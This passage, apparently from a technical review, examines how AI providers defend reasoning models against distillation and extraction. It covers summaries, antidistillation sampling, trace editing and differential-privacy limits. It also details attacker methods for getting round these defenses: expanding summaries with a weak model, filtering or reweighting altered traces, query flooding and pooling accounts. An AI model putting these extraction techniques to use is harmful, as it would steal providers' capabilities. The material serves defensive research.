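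Javaheri and colleagues tested whether this happens with summaries, using an open teacher so they could compare against its full traces. One model summarised the teacher's solutions step by step, leaving out the full derivations. A weak model with 3 billion parameters then expanded each summary back into a complete solution. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on either the real traces or the expanded summaries, then with reinforcement learning, and then repeated both stages on harder questions. GSM8K is the easiest of the three tests.

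| Training | GSM8K (%) | Minerva Math (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Expanded summaries | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Expanded summaries, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| Full traces, after a second round of both | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 |
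| Expanded summaries, after a second round of both | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 |

On the two harder tests, the gap closed after one round, and both students scored well above the one trained only with reinforcement learning. On the easy test, the gap remained, and the student with expanded summaries scored 36.7%, worse than with reinforcement learning alone. After the second round, the gap on the easy test closed, but a gap of 2 to 3 points opened on the harder tests. Javaheri and colleagues reasonably focus on hard problems because attackers want skills their own models lack, but their finding of "essentially no gap" holds for those problems after one round and only approximately after two.

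In control experiments, when the weak model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, the student did no better than with reinforcement learning alone, so the benefit did not come from the weak model alone. Training directly on the unexpanded summaries didn't help in the end either.

The team then ran the attack on the reasoning summaries shown to customers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the first two models, the team also had hidden traces, obtained through a weakness it reported to the companies. After reinforcement learning, students trained on expanded summaries did about as well as students trained on the real traces. The team found a similar pattern in one small student when the teacher used antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher's text to make it less useful for training.

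These results depend heavily on a single student, Llama-3.2-3B. Students from the Qwen2.5 family performed the same after reinforcement learning whether they had first trained on full traces, on expanded summaries or on nothing, so they can't be used to measure how much protection summaries give. Two other small models were too weak to be useful. The researchers lacked the resources for reinforcement learning on students above 3 billion parameters, and they avoided the most capable commercial models partly for safety reasons. All the experiments were in mathematics, and even the best student in the table got more than three quarters of MATH500 wrong.

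The questions were also easy for the teachers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of only 175 reasoning tokens on them, so its summaries had little to leave out.

### Must a useful answer also be useful for training?

Jiang and Javaheri et al. both conclude that a provider can't make its output much less useful to an attacker without making it less useful to everyone else. Javaheri et al. give the example of a proof. A researcher needs to see the steps, but an attacker can get them by making the same request. If a few steps are missing, a weak model can fill them in, and the result only has to be good enough to give the student model an occasional success. Removing so many steps that the weak model couldn't fill them in would presumably leave the researcher unable to follow the proof as well.

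This argument is convincing for proofs, explanations and worked solutions, where the customer is paying for the steps. It is weaker when the customer mostly wants a result. Someone who asks for the best chess move or the fault in a circuit may be happy with a one-line answer, even if the model reasoned for an hour to find it. The provider can then hide a great deal of the reasoning with little loss to that customer.

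An attacker who sees only a model's final answers can still use them as the answer key for reinforcement learning, a possibility Jiang mentions but doesn't test. An answer key only helps a student model that sometimes gets the answer right, so hiding the reasoning should protect best when problems are very hard and answers are short. None of these experiments tested that case properly.

Filling in the gaps in a summary may also be harder when the problem is difficult. A small model can expand "find the area of the circle" because the missing calculation is easier than the step the summary names. In a difficult proof, the summary could leave out the sentence that took the most insight. How well expansion works then depends on the attacker's own best model, and a well-funded laboratory would use something much better than a model with 3 billion parameters.

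Programming might be an exception, but the evidence conflicts on how. DistillGuard suggests that models can learn programming well from code without any reasoning, yet neither of Zhang and colleagues' student models got better at programming from GPT-5.4 mini's rebuilt traces. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in style, since the inversion model tends to write reasoning that suits maths. But R1's genuine traces also lowered Llama's programming score, so the setup may have been a poor test of coding.

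The best evidence for summaries comes from Anthropic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account, describes how the company tested its defenses by training models on transcripts from real use. The defenses include summarising the trace and shortening what Claude writes between actions when it works as an agent. They clearly reduced what the models gained in agentic coding and cybersecurity, but results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defenses "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. Javaheri and colleagues point out that Anthropic's test included no reinforcement learning after this training, so it may have measured the same temporary gap that they saw close in maths.

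Reinforcement learning of this kind needs answers that a program can check. A program can't check a negotiation strategy or legal advice, so a student that starts behind on such tasks might stay behind. An attacker could have another model grade the answers, and Javaheri and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported rivals using a closed model this way. Coarsening can do little to prevent this, because a grade out of ten is already about as coarse as an output can get. Hidden reasoning may also matter less for these tasks. In DistillGuard, removing the reasoning lowered the student's conversation score only from 8.20 to 7.74, although the student's own base model did the scoring.

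It isn't clear what happens with larger models. Published methods for training them often alternate distillation and reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek went through three such cycles, so the sequence that Javaheri and colleagues tested is realistic. Larger attackers also have better models for expanding summaries. But stronger teachers reason at greater length, and the small gap that opened after the second round may mean that full traces stay valuable as a student improves. If the gap stays that small, summaries will do little to slow a well-funded competitor, because expanding them would cost little compared with the reinforcement learning it would be paying for anyway.

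## Can answers be altered so that they help users but not a student model?

Summaries still contain enough of a model's reasoning for a student to learn from, so some researchers have tried altering the reasoning instead of shortening it. This approach, output perturbation, is the counterpart of the noise infusion that the Commerce Department has banned from official statistics. Census noise was random, but a provider needs text that leads customers to the right answer and teaches a student model little. Several methods lower a student's accuracy much more than the teacher's if the attacker trains on the text as received, but most of the benefit disappears if the attacker makes a little more effort.

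### Antidistillation sampling

A language model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) choose among these by favouring words that would make a student model trained on the output perform worse. The provider doesn't know which model an attacker will train, so it estimates this effect on a stand-in, called the proxy student.

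Suppose the proxy has parameters $\theta$ and gives the next token $x$ a probability $q_\theta(x)$. Training on that token moves the parameters a small step $\eta$ in the direction that makes $x$ more likely. The effect on the proxy's loss $\ell$, its error on a set of reasoning problems, is

$$\Delta(x)=\ell\big(\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(x)\big)-\ell(\theta)$$

If $\Delta(x)$ is positive, training on the token makes the proxy worse. Calculating this directly for every token in the vocabulary, at every step, would be hopelessly slow. But for small steps, $\Delta(x)$ is proportional to the product $\nabla\ell\cdot\nabla\log q_\theta(x)$, which also measures how much more likely $x$ becomes when the proxy gets worse at the problems. That is much cheaper to estimate:

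1. The provider calculates $g=\nabla\ell$ once, in advance, and makes two copies of the proxy, one nudged to do slightly worse on the problems and one to do slightly better.
2. Before each token, it runs both copies and compares their probabilities, using a small number $h$ for the size of the nudge:

$$\hat\Delta(x)=\frac{\log q_{\theta+hg}(x)-\log q_{\theta-hg}(x)}{2h}$$

3. The teacher, which gives $x$ a probability $p(x)$, picks its next token with a probability proportional to $p(x)\,e^{\lambda\hat\Delta(x)}$.

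The strength setting $\lambda$ controls how far the teacher departs from its normal choices. Suppose the teacher gives three continuations probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their values of $\lambda\hat\Delta$ are -0.5, 0 and 1, respectively. The probabilities become about 39%, 32% and 29%. If the provider doubles $\lambda$, they become about 18%, 24% and 59%, so the least likely continuation is now the most likely. A word with an original probability of one in 10,000 would stay below one in 1,000 at either setting, even if it had the same $\hat\Delta$ as the third continuation, so the text should remain fairly plausible.

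In one test of antidistillation sampling, on general knowledge, the teacher scored 72% and an ordinary distilled student scored up to 52%. Making the teacher's choices more random lowered its accuracy by 4% and left the student at 52%. Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by the same amount but cut the student's to as low as 40%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Libon and colleagues reported about 40% lower student accuracy for a 20% drop in the teacher's.

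### A game between teacher and student

An attacker who receives altered text doesn't have to treat all of it equally. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, model an attacker who gives the most useful examples more weight in training. For each prompt $x$ and output $y$, the undefended teacher has a distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over outputs, and the provider releases outputs from an altered distribution $\pi_{\text{rel}}$. The student then trains on a reweighted mix, $\pi_{\text{eff}}$. A function $v(x,y)$ measures how much training on an output would help the student. The provider moves first and tries to make the average value small, knowing that the student will then try to make it large:

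$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[v(x,y)]$$

The provider and the student each have a budget that limits an average KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The provider's fidelity budget limits how far $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ can move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, since customers are paying for the original teacher. The student's adaptation budget limits how far $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ can move from $\pi_{\text{rel}}$, since an attacker can only reweight outputs that the provider released. A student with an adaptation budget of zero is passive and gives all released outputs equal weight in training.

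If the other side's choice is fixed, the best responses are

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}\qquad\quad\pi_{\text{rel}}^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

Here $\eta$ and $\lambda$ depend on the budgets, and $\eta$ is no longer the training step. With $\eta=1$ in the student's formula, three equally likely traces worth 0, 1 and 2 would get 9%, 24% and 67% of the student's training weight. The provider's formula would shift probability the opposite way, towards the trace worth 0.

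Antidistillation sampling approximates the provider's formula, with $v$ measuring how much a training step on the output would reduce the proxy's loss. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the proxy's. It is high where the teacher is confident and the proxy isn't, which is probably where a student has most to learn. The formula then simplifies to

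$$\pi_{\text{rel}}^{*}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{stu}}^{\,\lambda}$$

where $\pi_{\text{stu}}$ is the proxy's distribution. They call this a product of experts. In the GSM8K test below, $\lambda$ was 0.65, so the weak proxy counted for more than the teacher. If the teacher gave two words probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the proxy gave them 20% and 80%, the released probabilities would be about 40% and 60%.

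The researchers tested both defenses on GSM8K and on MATH, which has harder problems from math competitions. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the student had 3 billion.

| Test and defense | Teacher (%) | Passive student (%) | Adaptive student (%) | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
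| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

Against antidistillation sampling, the adaptive student was about 50% more accurate than the passive one on both GSM8K and MATH. Against product of experts, it was 26% more accurate on GSM8K and 44% more accurate on MATH. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the passive student's accuracy by 23 points and the teacher's by only 5. But the adaptive student also loses only about 5 points, so the provider gives up nearly as much accuracy as the student loses. Product of experts does slightly better, though the difference is within the noise of the experiment, and it takes much less computing time.

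These figures probably overstate how well both defenses work, because the attacker in this experiment only reweighted text it already had, without sending another query or rewriting anything. The reweighting works partly because the altered traces vary widely in quality. One trace, about the speed of a spaceship, broke down into the word "raiding" repeated over and over, and an adaptive student can give such a trace almost no weight.

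### The same defense against different attackers

Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defense means little without a description of the attacker. They propose describing the attacker by its query budget (the total number of requests), its data budget (the number of different prompts it has), and its interface profile. The profile covers what a customer can send, what the provider does to the answer before returning it, and what the customer receives. They set no limit on what the attacker does on its own computers, because the provider can't restrict it.

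They then tested antidistillation sampling with the original models and 5,231 GSM8K questions, at five strengths that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. Every row of this table uses the same defense.

| Attacker | Result |
|---|---|
| Asks each question once and trains on the raw text | About 40% lower student accuracy for a 20% drop in the teacher's |
| Also deletes repetitive passages | Recovers much of the loss, and training on the text now helps the student at every strength |
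| Also sends at least twice as many queries as it has questions | Recovers almost everything at the three weakest settings |
| Also uses one extra input channel | Gains about 5 more points, and with enough queries recovers almost everything at every strength |

The extra input channel is an optional feature that lets customers influence the reply by means other than the prompt. Some companies offer it, but Anthropic has removed it from recent Claude models. A provider could therefore adopt a defense that passed its tests and then lose most of the protection through a convenience feature its security team hadn't considered.

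Giving the attacker a larger query budget is reasonable because the defense makes honest customers send more queries too. If a defended teacher had a 70% chance of solving each problem, a customer who retried until it succeeded would need about 1.4 attempts on average. Libon and colleagues call the number of queries this customer needs the "matched-utility budget". An attacker with only this budget recovered nearly all of the student's accuracy at the stronger settings, where the teacher makes more mistakes. This comparison assumes that both customer and attacker can recognise a wrong answer, which is easy with school maths and much harder with legal advice.

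Repeating a query would help an attacker less if the same question always got the same noise, as in the cell key method for census tables. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this idea for language models, called lossless anti-distillation sampling, which ties together the randomness in answers to similar prompts from different accounts. An attacker who spreads queries over many accounts therefore gets less variety, while an individual customer should notice no difference.

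### After reinforcement learning

A student that has learned little from altered text may still catch up later, because reinforcement learning needs only an occasional success to build on. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. They considered that even the weakest reduced accuracy too much for a provider to use. Their main student was Qwen2.5-0.5B, and they repeated the two milder settings with Llama-3.2-3B and a larger teacher. The table gives average scores on three maths tests, before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

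| Text the student trained on | Qwen before RL (%) | Qwen after RL (%) | Llama before RL (%) | Llama after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Altered, teacher loses 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Altered, teacher loses 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Altered, teacher loses 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | not tested | not tested |

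With Qwen, the damage from the two milder settings disappeared after reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that testing a defense before this stage can give a false sense of security. But the Qwen student that had never seen the teacher's text did just as well, at 40.3%, so Qwen models test this defense no better than they tested summaries.

The Llama results are more informative because unaltered text did help, by 3.6 points. The defense worked here. The two students trained on altered text finished 5.6 and 6.5 points behind the one trained on unaltered text, and slightly behind the student that had only reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may have had a worse teacher, which is plausible, but either way the altered text would not have helped an attacker. So the evidence that reinforcement learning undoes antidistillation sampling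 is weaker than the evidence that it undoes summaries. It is also unclear whether the Llama students would have stayed behind if the team had cleaned the text first.

### Removing sentences, editing traces and changing the model

Later designs try to reduce both the computation that antidistillation sampling requires and the visible damage it does to the text. An attacker who can see which traces are damaged can throw them away.

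Hartman and colleagues' method, TARS, deletes sentences from the teacher's reasoning after the model has finished writing. It measures which sentences receive the most attention from the teacher's later reasoning and removes up to a fixed number of them, starting with remarks about uncertainty, planning and checking, such as a sentence that identifies a mistake. It keeps the statement of the problem and the final answer. The teacher's accuracy can't fall, because the answer doesn't change. Since TARS only removes parts of a genuine trace, it is output coarsening, although Hartman and colleagues present it as a form of data poisoning.

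Hartman and colleagues tested TARS against an attacker who asked each question four more times and kept the longest response, hoping to find the one with the fewest deletions. This didn't help the student and sometimes made it worse. Against antidistillation sampling, the same attacker clearly improved its student after adding a filter for repetition. They didn't report testing TARS against a model that fills in the missing sentences, which is the obvious next step because that approach works well with summaries.

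How noticeable TARS's edits are depends on the measure. On MATH, removing five sentences lowered another model's rating of the traces from 4.62 to 4.34 out of 5, and removing 30 lowered it to 2.56. The edited traces were closer in meaning to the originals than text from antidistillation sampling was, but they scored worse on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model and is therefore a natural basis for a filter. On GSM8K, where traces are short, removing 15 sentences left little reasoning to read and cut the rating from 4.89 to 1.73.

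*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) also starts from a finished trace, but makes its presentation more complicated to try to divert the student from the core reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports a larger effect, with rewritten traces lowering a student's score on a general knowledge test to about 10%, close to random guessing. Changing only 30 tokens in each trace had a limited effect. Allouah and colleagues found that this kind of rewriting can significantly reduce trace quality, so customers may also struggle to follow the traces.

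Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, train a small add-on to the teacher that changes its token probabilities. They use a proxy student only during that training. A batch of answers took 25.8 seconds with the plain teacher, 31.5 with the add-on and 89.2 with antidistillation sampling. With the teacher at about 79% on GSM8K, the student scored 47.7% with the add-on and 50.8% with antidistillation sampling.

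That lead disappeared when the attacker discarded the fifth of the traces with the highest perplexity. The student then scored 51.8% against the add-on and 50.0% against antidistillation sampling, in a single run of each. At a stronger setting, filtering raised the student's score against the add-on from 34.2% to 44.6%. Dao and colleagues haven't tested paraphrasing, or attackers who check answers before training on them.

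A provider could also reserve altered text for suspected attackers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) adjusts the teacher's internal calculations for flagged users so that it writes in one of four awkward styles. In one style the teacher digresses into an irrelevant problem, and in another it follows a wrong approach before correcting itself. The provider switches styles at random so that attackers can't easily spot a pattern. Student models lost roughly 6% to 12% of their accuracy in maths.

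A light paraphrasing program didn't undo the damage, but a 14-billion-parameter model that rewrote the traces in plain language did. After this rewriting, some of the most disruptive styles became especially easy to learn from, because they had made the traces longer and more detailed. The method also needs a very good detector, because when only half of the student's training answers came in the altered styles, the student did about as well as it did with none. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assumed such a detector was available and didn't measure the harm to honest users flagged by mistake.

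Some outputs leave little room for alteration. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes an attack that copies a model's ability to grade other models' answers. A defense that retrained the teacher's last layer to disrupt a proxy student lowered the copied grader's accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is unsurprising, since the defense is also meant to keep the grades useful to customers, and the attacker wants the same correct grades.

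### The cost to customers

Reasoning summaries don't change the final answer, but antidistillation sampling makes it less reliable. In the GSM8K experiment by Allouah and colleagues, the sampling raised the teacher's error rate from 13% to 18%, about 40% more mistakes. Editing the trace afterwards avoids these extra errors but makes the customer's explanation worse.

Accuracy scores don't show all of this damage. Dao and colleagues describe teachers that reach the right answer through reasoning full of meaningless fragments, sometimes in the wrong language. In an audit, they judged only 36 of 50 traces from their own add-on and 31 of 50 from antidistillation sampling to be strictly valid. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how easily a reader could check each step, and product of experts scored much closer to the undefended teacher than antidistillation sampling did.

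The census officials' argument that users can see coarsening but not noise is stronger here, because a provider, unlike an agency, has good reason to keep its method secret. Ngo and Chattopadhyay want attackers to believe they are receiving the normal product. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that the company's interface could silently add fabricated tool descriptions to a session. A developer who reads an altered trace to find out why an answer went wrong could spend hours on a mistake that the provider inserted.

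Customers who receive altered text still see something like a full trace, which is an advantage over a summary. Savani and colleagues present their method partly as a way for companies to avoid hiding reasoning. The largest providers already hide it, so they would benefit only if they started showing traces again or altered the visible answers, which customers rely on directly. For a customer who needs to check the reasoning, an accurate summary is probably better than a longer trace with deliberate faults.

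## Could differential privacy or another formal guarantee protect a capability?

Differential privacy gave the Census Bureau a way to add up how much information many data releases reveal together. A model provider that wanted the same guarantee for millions of answers would first have to choose which secret to protect, and a skill is poorly suited to being that secret.

### A record and a pattern

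The 2020 census system hides whether a particular resident of Lincoln County filled in the form, but not that nearly everyone there is white. This is deliberate, because statistics are useful only if people can learn population patterns from them. A capability is also a pattern. A model that can find greatest common divisors has learned a rule, and hiding any one example of that rule still leaves the others to learn it from.

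One method of private training, PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), depends on this difference. Several teacher models train on separate sets of private data and then vote on the labels for public data. A student model trains on the noisy results of these votes, and its owner can then publish the student (Demelius, Kern and Trügler, 2023, *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning*).

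Suppose 100 teachers, each trained on different patients, vote 90 to 10 that a public scan shows a tumour. The developer adds random noise averaging ten votes in size to each total and uses the label with the higher result. The wrong label wins about 0.08% of the time. Removing one patient's record affects only one teacher, so at worst the vote becomes 89 to 11, and the wrong label then wins 0.10% of the time. Someone who sees the label can therefore learn very little about whether that patient was in the data, but the student almost always gets the right label. PATE is a form of distillation, and it works because differential privacy for records does not stop the student from learning the skill.

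Protecting the training data therefore doesn't protect the model. Tramèr and colleagues describe an extreme case, a training method that discards its data and sets every weight to zero. The method is perfectly private because no record affects the result, but an attacker can still recover every weight by solving equations. They suggested applying differential privacy to the model's parameters instead, so that an attacker couldn't use the answers to distinguish two models with very similar parameters. They left open how this would work and what privacy budget it would need.

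Guarantees about individual queries have the same limitation. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a classifier return the label that wins a vote over many slightly altered copies of the input. When the vote is decisive, the method can certify that every input within a certain distance would get the same label, so the label reveals little about which input the customer sent. Against an attack that reconstructs faces resembling a face classifier's training data, the method cut the success rate from 73% to 21%, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.4%.

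The method did much less against distillation. When Jin and colleagues tested it on an image classifier, the student's accuracy fell along with the teacher's, so at least part of the protection came from giving every user worse answers. They say the method isn't designed to stop an attacker from learning a model's overall behaviour over many queries.

### Hiding the line between two labels

*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) introduces boundary differential privacy, a guarantee designed specifically against model extraction. Many attacks on classifiers work by locating the boundary where the label changes, so the method adds noise only to answers near it. The provider chooses a distance $\Delta$ and treats any query closer than that to the boundary as sensitive. To check this, the provider moves each input value up and down by $\Delta$ and sees whether the label changes. For a mushroom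 classifier with 113 inputs, this can take 226 extra predictions per query.

Suppose two sensitive queries have true labels $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the provider returns $A(y_1)$ and $A(y_2)$. The guarantee is that

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{\Pr[\,y_1=y_2\mid A(y_1),A(y_2)\,]}{\Pr[\,y_1\ne y_2\mid A(y_1),A(y_2)\,]}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

At a small epsilon, an attacker who sees both answers can hardly tell whether the two true labels match. A provider with two classes can achieve this by giving the wrong label with probability

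$$\frac12-\frac{\sqrt{e^{2\varepsilon}-1}}{2+2e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The original experiments set epsilon at 0.01. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) reports the resulting flip probability as 0.48, although the formula gives about 0.465. Either way, answers near the boundary are flipped almost half the time, while answers further away stay exact.

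Zheng and colleagues' inequality covers only two answers at a time, so it doesn't support their claim that an attacker can't locate the boundary within the sensitive zone however many queries they send. With a flip probability of 0.465, an attacker can send 800 slightly different queries from a small region on one side of the boundary, and the majority answer will be right about 98% of the time. Xian and colleagues prove, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues did, that an attacker with enough answers can recover a classifier if each label it returns is more likely to be right than wrong. The defense fully hides the labels only at a flip probability of one half.

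The method also needs a permanent record of its answers across all accounts, so that repeating a query never gives an attacker fresh noise to average out.

Accounts of how well the defense held up differ somewhat. By Xian and colleagues' reading of the original results, after 1,000 queries users got the right label about 90% of the time and the attacker's copy matched the original model on about 62% of inputs. By 20,000 queries, both figures were moving towards 80%. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) puts the extraction rate near 90% when the number of queries is large.

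Li and colleagues also attacked the defense by sending the same queries many times and averaging the results. On three datasets, their copies agreed with the original on 61% to 67% of inputs after 1,000 queries and on 88% after 20,000. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, concludes that this attack broke the defense. That may overstate the result for the published design, which stores its answers, so repeating the exact same query should not help an attacker. Zheng, Ye and colleagues, in *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, later extended the defense to classifiers with more than two classes and kept the stored answers.

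Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, blame the fixed epsilon, which keeps the noise the same no matter how much the attacker has already learned. Their system estimates how much information about the training data its answers have revealed so far. As the estimate approaches a limit, the system lowers epsilon, which makes the answers noisier.

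In tests on four small datasets, repeated queries produced copies with over 80% accuracy, both when the model was protected by boundary differential privacy and when its scores were rounded to two decimal places. The monitoring system kept the copies' accuracy between 50% and 60%. After 20,000 queries, the protected model's own accuracy ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the monitoring system's settings.

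The improved system loses the formal guarantee, because it estimates leakage from correlations and doesn't prove a limit on it. In one example with a spam filter, it estimated that the attacker had extracted 61% of the model when the true figure was 70%. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their defense slows the attack but doesn't eliminate it. It also has a problem that Zheng and colleagues had raised about monitoring in general. Attackers can work together, so the provider has to count everyone's queries together, and ordinary use can then trigger the defense. An attacker could presumably make the service worse for everybody by using up the limit.

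### Treating the whole model as the secret

A provider could aim for a much stronger guarantee by treating any two models as neighbours. Its answers would then have to be almost equally likely whether they came from the best model in the world or from one that knew nothing. This would protect a capability, but composition shows how much usefulness the answers would lose.

Suppose the guarantee has to cover 16 million answers, about the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the three laboratories it accused in February. The total epsilon is 1 and $\delta$ is one in a million. Under advanced composition, the epsilon for each answer must satisfy

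$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2\cdot 16{,}000{,}000\cdot\ln(1{,}000{,}000)}+16{,}000{,}000\,\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)=1$$

The square root is about 21,026, so each answer gets an epsilon of about 0.000046. For a yes/no question, the most accurate answer allowed is right with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which here is 50.001%. In 100,000 answers, the customer would get about one more right than by tossing a coin.

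| Answers covered by a total epsilon of 1 | Epsilon for each answer | Chance that a yes/no answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 100 | 0.018 | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 50.05% |
| 16 million | 0.000046 | 50.001% |

A larger budget doesn't help much. With the Census Bureau's budget of 17.14 for data about people, the last figure in the table rises only to about 50.014%. Giving customers the right answer 90% of the time requires an epsilon of 2.2 per answer, for a total of 35 million under basic composition. Jin and colleagues needed epsilons of this size to train a face classifier privately, and they say such values have no quantitative meaning.

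These figures assume independent noise on every answer, and the composition formula gives an upper limit on the loss, so a cleverer method might do better. There is a ceiling on how much better, at least if $\delta$ is zero. Two sets of probabilities that never differ by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ can't be very far apart, and the answers can therefore carry at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

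units of information about which model produced them. At a total epsilon of 1 this is 0.46, or about two thirds of a bit. One reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question carries a whole bit. If the 16 million questions are unrelated to each other, no method can raise the average accuracy above about 50.01%.

A cleverer method could gain more by using public knowledge. If an open model already answers a question correctly, the provider can return the open model's answer without using any privacy budget, because that answer reveals nothing secret. But the provider would then give good answers only to questions that an open model can already answer.

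Tramèr and colleagues' suggestion of hiding only small differences between models would require much less noise. In the earlier example of a logistic regression with a single weight of 0.5, suppose the provider adds random noise averaging 0.01 to each score. If an attacker queries the input 1 sixteen million times, a total epsilon of 1 hides only changes to the weight smaller than about 0.000002. The attacker can't learn the exact weight, but can learn it to five decimal places, which is enough for a nearly perfect copy.

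The provider could also define neighbours as two versions of a model that differ in one skill, such as writing exploits for software flaws. It would then need to add noise only to answers that use the skill. Customers who want that skill would still face the situation in the table, because the noise would affect the answers they pay for.

### Does every useful answer teach a student?

The budget calculation rules out one kind of guarantee. Jiang and Javaheri and colleagues point to a broader obstacle, that whatever helps users also helps a student learn. Spelled out, the argument has several premises:

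1. Customers pay for the model because its answers are right more often than the ones they could get elsewhere.
2. The provider can't tell an attacker's questions from a customer's, so both get answers of the same quality.
3. The attacker's answers therefore contain information about how to do the task that the attacker didn't have.
4. Mistakes in the answers don't prevent a student from learning, given enough examples.
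5. The student is capable of learning the task from examples, and the attacker can afford enough of them.

If all five claims are true, the student learns the skill. The claim about what customers pay for is hard to dispute, although some choose a provider for its speed, price or convenience. The claim that attackers look like customers is sometimes false, and a provider that can identify attackers has a defense, but one that depends on detection rather than on a guarantee about the answers.

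Whether mistakes in a model's outputs hinder copying depends on the kind of mistake. A student can average out independent errors, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed for labels that are wrong up to 40% of the time. Consistent errors carry over to the copy, but customers receive them too. Errors therefore help as a defense only if they mislead a student more than they mislead customers, which antidistillation sampling tries to achieve.

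The premise about learning from examples isn't true of every function. A service could encrypt messages with a secret key, and customers could use it for years without anyone being able to learn from the results how to encrypt a new message. The argument therefore can't be a theorem about all useful services. It is much more convincing for AI models, because they learned their skills from data, and if one network could learn a skill that way, another probably can too.

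Copying the capability may still be difficult, because the original model may have learned from far more data and feedback than an attacker could collect, and a short answer to one hard problem reveals little about how to solve another.

The strongest reply to the argument is that one customer may need only a few dozen answers, while an attacker needs millions. Giving each customer a separate privacy budget would not let a provider exploit this difference, as the table shows. With a budget of 1 for 100 yes/no questions, a customer gets the right answer 50.5% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require a budget of about 220 per customer, which would make the formal limit meaningless.

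The difference in quantity is a reason to cap the number of accurate answers each customer can get, not to make all the answers noisy. Such a cap protects a skill only if learning it takes many examples. The hate speech detector described below took only 1,000 queries to copy fairly well, and student models that already have most of a skill may need few additional examples. Attackers can also pool accounts, and a cap on the whole service wouldn't solve that, because honest customers together presumably ask for far more answers than any attacker needs.

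### What formal frameworks prove about the best defense

Two groups have tried to define the privacy of a model without using the census idea of a record. Both compare how much a defense hurts the attacker with how much it hurts users.

Xian and colleagues score each pair of attack and defense on two scales from 0 to 1. For a classifier, the user's score is the share of returned labels that match the original model's, and the attacker's score is the share of inputs on which the copy matches the original. If the two scores are equal, the defense has harmed users and the attacker equally. In one of their examples, the user's score was 86% and the attacker's was 92%, so the defense did more harm to users than to the attacker. In another, with milder changes and less varied queries, the user's score was 98% and the attacker's was 90%.

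Their main theorem describes a defense that makes the scores equal. The provider picks a set of questions and answers them at random, with a 50% chance of either label, and answers all other questions correctly. It chooses the set so that a plausible rival model disagrees with the real one on exactly those questions. Suppose they make up 20% of all questions. Users then get 90% of their labels right. The real model and the rival fit the answers equally well, so the attacker has to guess between them. A right guess gives a perfect copy and a wrong one gives a copy that is right on 80% of questions, so the attacker's average accuracy is also 90%.

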